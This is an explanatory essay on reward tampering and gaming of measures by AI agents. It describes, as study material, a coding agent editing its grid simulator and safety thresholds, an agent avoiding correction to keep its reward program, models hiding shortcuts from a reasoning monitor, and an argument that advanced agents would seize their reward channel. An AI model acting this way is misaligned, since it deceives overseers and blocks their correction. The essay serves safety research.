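A measure can leave out many harms and still reduce harm overall. Suppose a group of warehouses has 100 injuries a year, 40 of them from collisions with robots. If a collision budget prevents 80% of the collision injuries, there are 32 fewer of them. The budget then increases total injuries only if other injuries rise from 60 to more than 92, an increase of over 53%. Other injuries need not rise at all if preventing collisions doesn't make other work more dangerous. Better brakes, for example, could prevent collisions without making anyone unload shelves faster.

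This is a reasonable defence of costs that people can connect to known injuries. It also sets a fair standard, since without a partial measure there is often no measure at all, or only a manager's impression. But other injuries could rise sharply, given the higher rate of minor injuries at Amazon's robotic centres, and someone would have to weigh these against the serious injuries prevented.

A lower cost is not enough to show that people are safer, because training aims to lower it either way. The best evidence would come from counting harms that the robots were not trained to reduce. A firm with 40 similar warehouses could choose 20 at random to receive robots trained with the collision budget and keep the existing robots in the other 20. People outside the robot team would then record every injury for a year, whatever its cause, and ask workers about pain they had not reported. They would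 also test the stop buttons and record near misses, since a year may be too short to see a rare accident.

If total harm fell in the first group, the budget would have helped, even though it covered only some of the ways people get hurt. If only the collision count fell, the firm would know only that its robots were better at avoiding recorded collisions. The firm would need to repeat the comparison after training the robots harder.

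## Whether the agent can change what is measured

A collision count that passed such a trial could still become inaccurate if the robots later found a way to affect it. An agent might alter the sensor, the program that calculates the score, or what human evaluators see. If the objective counts people's utilities, as the considerate objective does, the agent might also change what people want.

### An agent that maintains a power grid

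Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

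Suppose the grid normally has 90 protective shutdowns and 10 equipment failures a year. With looser thresholds, it has 20 shutdowns and 15 failures, while the yearly chance of a catastrophic blackout rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The outage count falls by 65%, from 100 to 35, and the first year has a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophic blackout.

Fewer outages indicated a safer grid only because the thresholds were strict, and the agent could edit those thresholds. The outage count therefore stopped being a reliable measure of safety, even though it still included every outage. The simulation tests should have exposed the danger, but they failed too because the agent could also edit the simulator.

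The utility could forbid changes to the thresholds and the simulator, but the agent might then lower the count in another way, such as postponing repairs that require a planned outage. The case is a thought experiment, but Marklund and colleagues compare it to reports of coding agents that changed the tests for their own code to raise their benchmark scores.

### Tampering with the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intend:

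observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Sₜ denotes the state at time t, Θₜ the current settings of the program that calculates the reward, and Θ* the settings that would express what the designers want. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes Θₜ. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

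An agent can also leave the program intact and give it false information. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

They separate both kinds of tampering from cases in which the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Editing the grid simulator is clearly tampering, but loosening the thresholds is harder to classify because the outage counter still works and receives correct information. The distinction matters because a remedy for tampering may not fix a badly chosen reward.

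Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of cause and effect to find out when an agent could gain by tampering with its reward program. If no causal chain runs from the agent's actions, through the program, to the quantity the agent maximises, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering, however capable it is. If there is such a chain, the agent might gain by tampering but need not, so the diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists.

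### Whether an agent would want the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may try to control its reward even if people always send it correctly. The agent has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. A large reward could mean that its goal is to bring about something in the world that satisfies people, or that its goal is to get the reward sent. They argue that no observation can refute the second interpretation.

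Suppose a manager sends a robot a 1 whenever an aisle is clear. The robot's reward might depend on the aisle or on the number it receives. Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the manager is accurate. The robot could test them by blocking the aisle and sending itself a 1. It would then receive a 1, as the second hypothesis predicts. The experiment could not favour the first hypothesis, because the robot learns about its reward only from the numbers it receives.

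A robot that drew this conclusion would have a reason to take over the channel and stop people from taking it back. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent can intervene in its reward and that an advanced agent would probably beat people in a contest over it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that a simple system with a restricted set of actions may have no way to intervene, while an advanced system with internet access could have many. The agent must also take the second hypothesis seriously enough to test it. A robot that strongly expected at the start that rewards concern the aisle might never try the experiment.

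The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a more basic objection, that trained agents do not generally try to maximise reward. It concerns methods such as PPO, in which reward makes some behaviour more likely without necessarily becoming the trained system's goal. A robot that never interfered with its reward during training was never reinforced for doing so. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Cohen and colleagues' argument fits best with agents that explicitly plan to get reward.

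Evidence suggests that some language models take account of how they will be scored. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning went on. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. This would be hard to explain if the model had only learned a fixed habit. But gaming a task falls far short of taking control of the reward, so these results support only part of Cohen and colleagues' argument.

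### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to detect cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor with access to this reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. A developer might therefore want to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

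Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's longer safety report:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
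| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise meant 26% more hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

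A penalty on a visible sign gives a model two ways to improve its score. It can stop taking shortcuts, which may cost it reward on the task, or it can stop mentioning them, which costs nothing. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this kind of incentive in agents that receive a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. A violation pays if:

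gain from the violation > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a shortcut earns a model 10 points and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 50. If the model's reasoning reveals 90% of its shortcuts, each one loses it 35 points on average. If it learns to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning and detection falls to 1%, each one gains it 9.5 points on average. The penalty would then have to exceed 1,000 to deter it, and every false alarm would subtract that much from a model that had taken no shortcut. Baum argues that better monitors help but leave this incentive in place, so further training can make an agent less safe by teaching it to avoid detection.

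Google compared its result with a similar run without the reasoning in view. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But the penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so it cannot establish how large the effect would be in another model or with a weaker penalty. The comparison of mentions also does not establish that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since the task reward alone could have caused it.

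The result also doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, because a shortcut that has become routine may need no written reasoning. The figures exclude any hacks that Google could not recognise from the solutions.

Another experiment suggests that a model's written reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises mentions of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models with a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original model. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may have happened because the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged them from starting.

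The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may be far less likely to cheat during complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Google's run is a reason to check such improvements against what models did as well as what they wrote.

### Changing what people want

An objective that measures people's satisfaction can go up because the agent gives people more of what they want or because it changes what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover the second case. Its *dynamic reward MDP* defines a set of possible preferences for a person, with a separate reward function for each. The same event can therefore receive a different reward after the person's preferences change, and the AI system's actions can influence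 that change. The paper finds that existing alignment methods may systematically encourage questionable influence when preferences can change this way.

Suppose an app recommends either documentaries or celebrity gossip for 100 days. At first, the user values a day of documentaries at 5 and a day of gossip at 2. After ten days of gossip, the user's tastes change, and the user values each further day of gossip at 9. Documentaries don't change the user's tastes.

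| Preferences used to judge each plan | Documentaries every day | Gossip every day |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the start | 500 | 200 |
| Those the user has on each day | 500 | 830 |
| Those the user has at the end | 500 | 900 |

An app that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will choose gossip, even though the user would have rejected that plan at the start. The ratings are all sincere, so checking them for errors would find none.

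Judging by the initial preferences avoids this, but it would also block changes that people welcome. The same utilities could describe somebody who dislikes the first ten days of violin lessons and then comes to love playing. Most people would approve of the lessons, and some would object to the gossip. To tell the two cases apart, designers need a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable that does not come from the utilities. The human power objective does not count satisfaction, but it can reward a robot for giving people useful false beliefs.

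Everitt and colleagues cite, as a hypothesis, Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms may already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives a much simpler example of influence, in which an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly. This gives the algorithm an incentive to tell the user the password.

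### Judging plans by the present objective

One remedy for tampering is to have the agent evaluate the future with its current reward program. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps, instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Replacing the program with one that always gives the maximum score then brings no improvement, because the agent still scores the result with the current program.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. The designers want only the diamond there, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program's settings itself by stepping on certain squares. The table shows what each type of agent does if it behaves optimally.

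| What the agent maximises | What happens to the reward program | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | The agent sets it to reward both | Rocks and the diamond |
| The present objective, allowing for later changes | The agent avoids the user to preserve it | Rocks |
| The present objective, as if it will never change | The user corrects it | The diamond |
| Its best estimate of the intended objective | The agent goes to the user to learn more | The diamond |

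The second agent doesn't tamper with the settings but resists correction, because a corrected program would lead it to stop collecting rocks. The third ignores how a correction would affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to resist one, but it also cannot prepare for one. It might spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and then have to take them out again. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to let people change it.

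Even the third agent may have an incentive to tamper unless certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the program, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

The fourth agent can plan for several possible objectives, which may make it more careful. But its designers have to specify how people's feedback, including feedback the agent has corrupted, relates to what those people want. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forceful interrogation.

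False inputs need a separate remedy. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, so a program that counts the diamonds in view counts the pictures too. Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating the reward from the beliefs about the world that the agent uses for planning. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures can still keep track of the real diamond. The approach works only if the reward program interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

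In the grid example, if the designers treated the simulator as part of the reward program, an agent that judged plans by its present objective would gain nothing from editing the simulator. It would judge its code by whether it would pass the existing tests. But it would still gain by loosening the thresholds, because that would reduce the number of outages the existing counter records. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward, and they leave the work of turning these designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later research.

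### Asking about actions the agent does not take

Another approach separates approval from the action that could corrupt it. Everitt and colleagues mention methods that ask people about hypothetical situations, sometimes called *decoupled feedback*. In one simple version, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, performs one and asks a person to evaluate the other.

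Suppose a robot works half the time and tampers with its approval system the other half. Working deserves an approval of 0.8 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering makes the system record a 1 for any action it rates at that step. If the system rates the action the robot has just performed, working scores 0.8 and tampering scores 1, so training reinforces tampering.

With separate questions, tampering raises the score of whichever action the question is about. Working then averages 0.9, because half the answers are a correct 0.8 and half are a false 1. Tampering averages 0.5, because half the answers are a correct 0 and half are a false 1. Training therefore now reinforces working.

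The protection works only if the tampering affects all answers alike. If the tampering made the system give a 1 to tampering and a 0 to working, the averages would be 0.4 for working and 0.5 for tampering, and training would again reinforce tampering. The protection would also disappear if one act of tampering corrupted every later answer, because both actions would then score 1.

As in short-horizon training, the main drawback is that people judge actions without seeing their results, so they may reject good actions or approve a harmful one because its description sounds reasonable. This approach would help with the grid only if the evaluator understood that looser thresholds were dangerous.

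### Keeping some measures out of training

Developers can also use a measure only to check a system, never as a reward or penalty. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. Training then puts less direct pressure on the models to remove evidence of shortcuts from their reasoning. But developers who see a shortcut in the reasoning have to find and repair the task or grader that rewarded it, which takes more work than training the model not to mention it.

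A measure can still become a target if developers use it to choose between systems. Suppose they train ten versions of a model that all take shortcuts equally often, but some mention the shortcuts less often in their reasoning. If the developers release the version with the fewest mentions, they choose the one whose reasoning is least informative about shortcuts, even though they never trained on the measure.

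The grid's operator could give an outside team a separate copy of the simulator that the coding agent cannot edit. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get round most defences. The separate copy would still stop an agent that could edit only the original simulator, and testing the new thresholds on that copy might reveal the danger before it caused a blackout.

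The outside team would also have to decide how much to tell the agent about a failed test. If the agent received the details and revised its code until the test passed, it would be optimising for that test too. The team could instead report the failure only to the engineers, and hold some tests back for the final decision on whether to use the code. If earlier results had influenced changes to the code, the team would need new tests for the next version.
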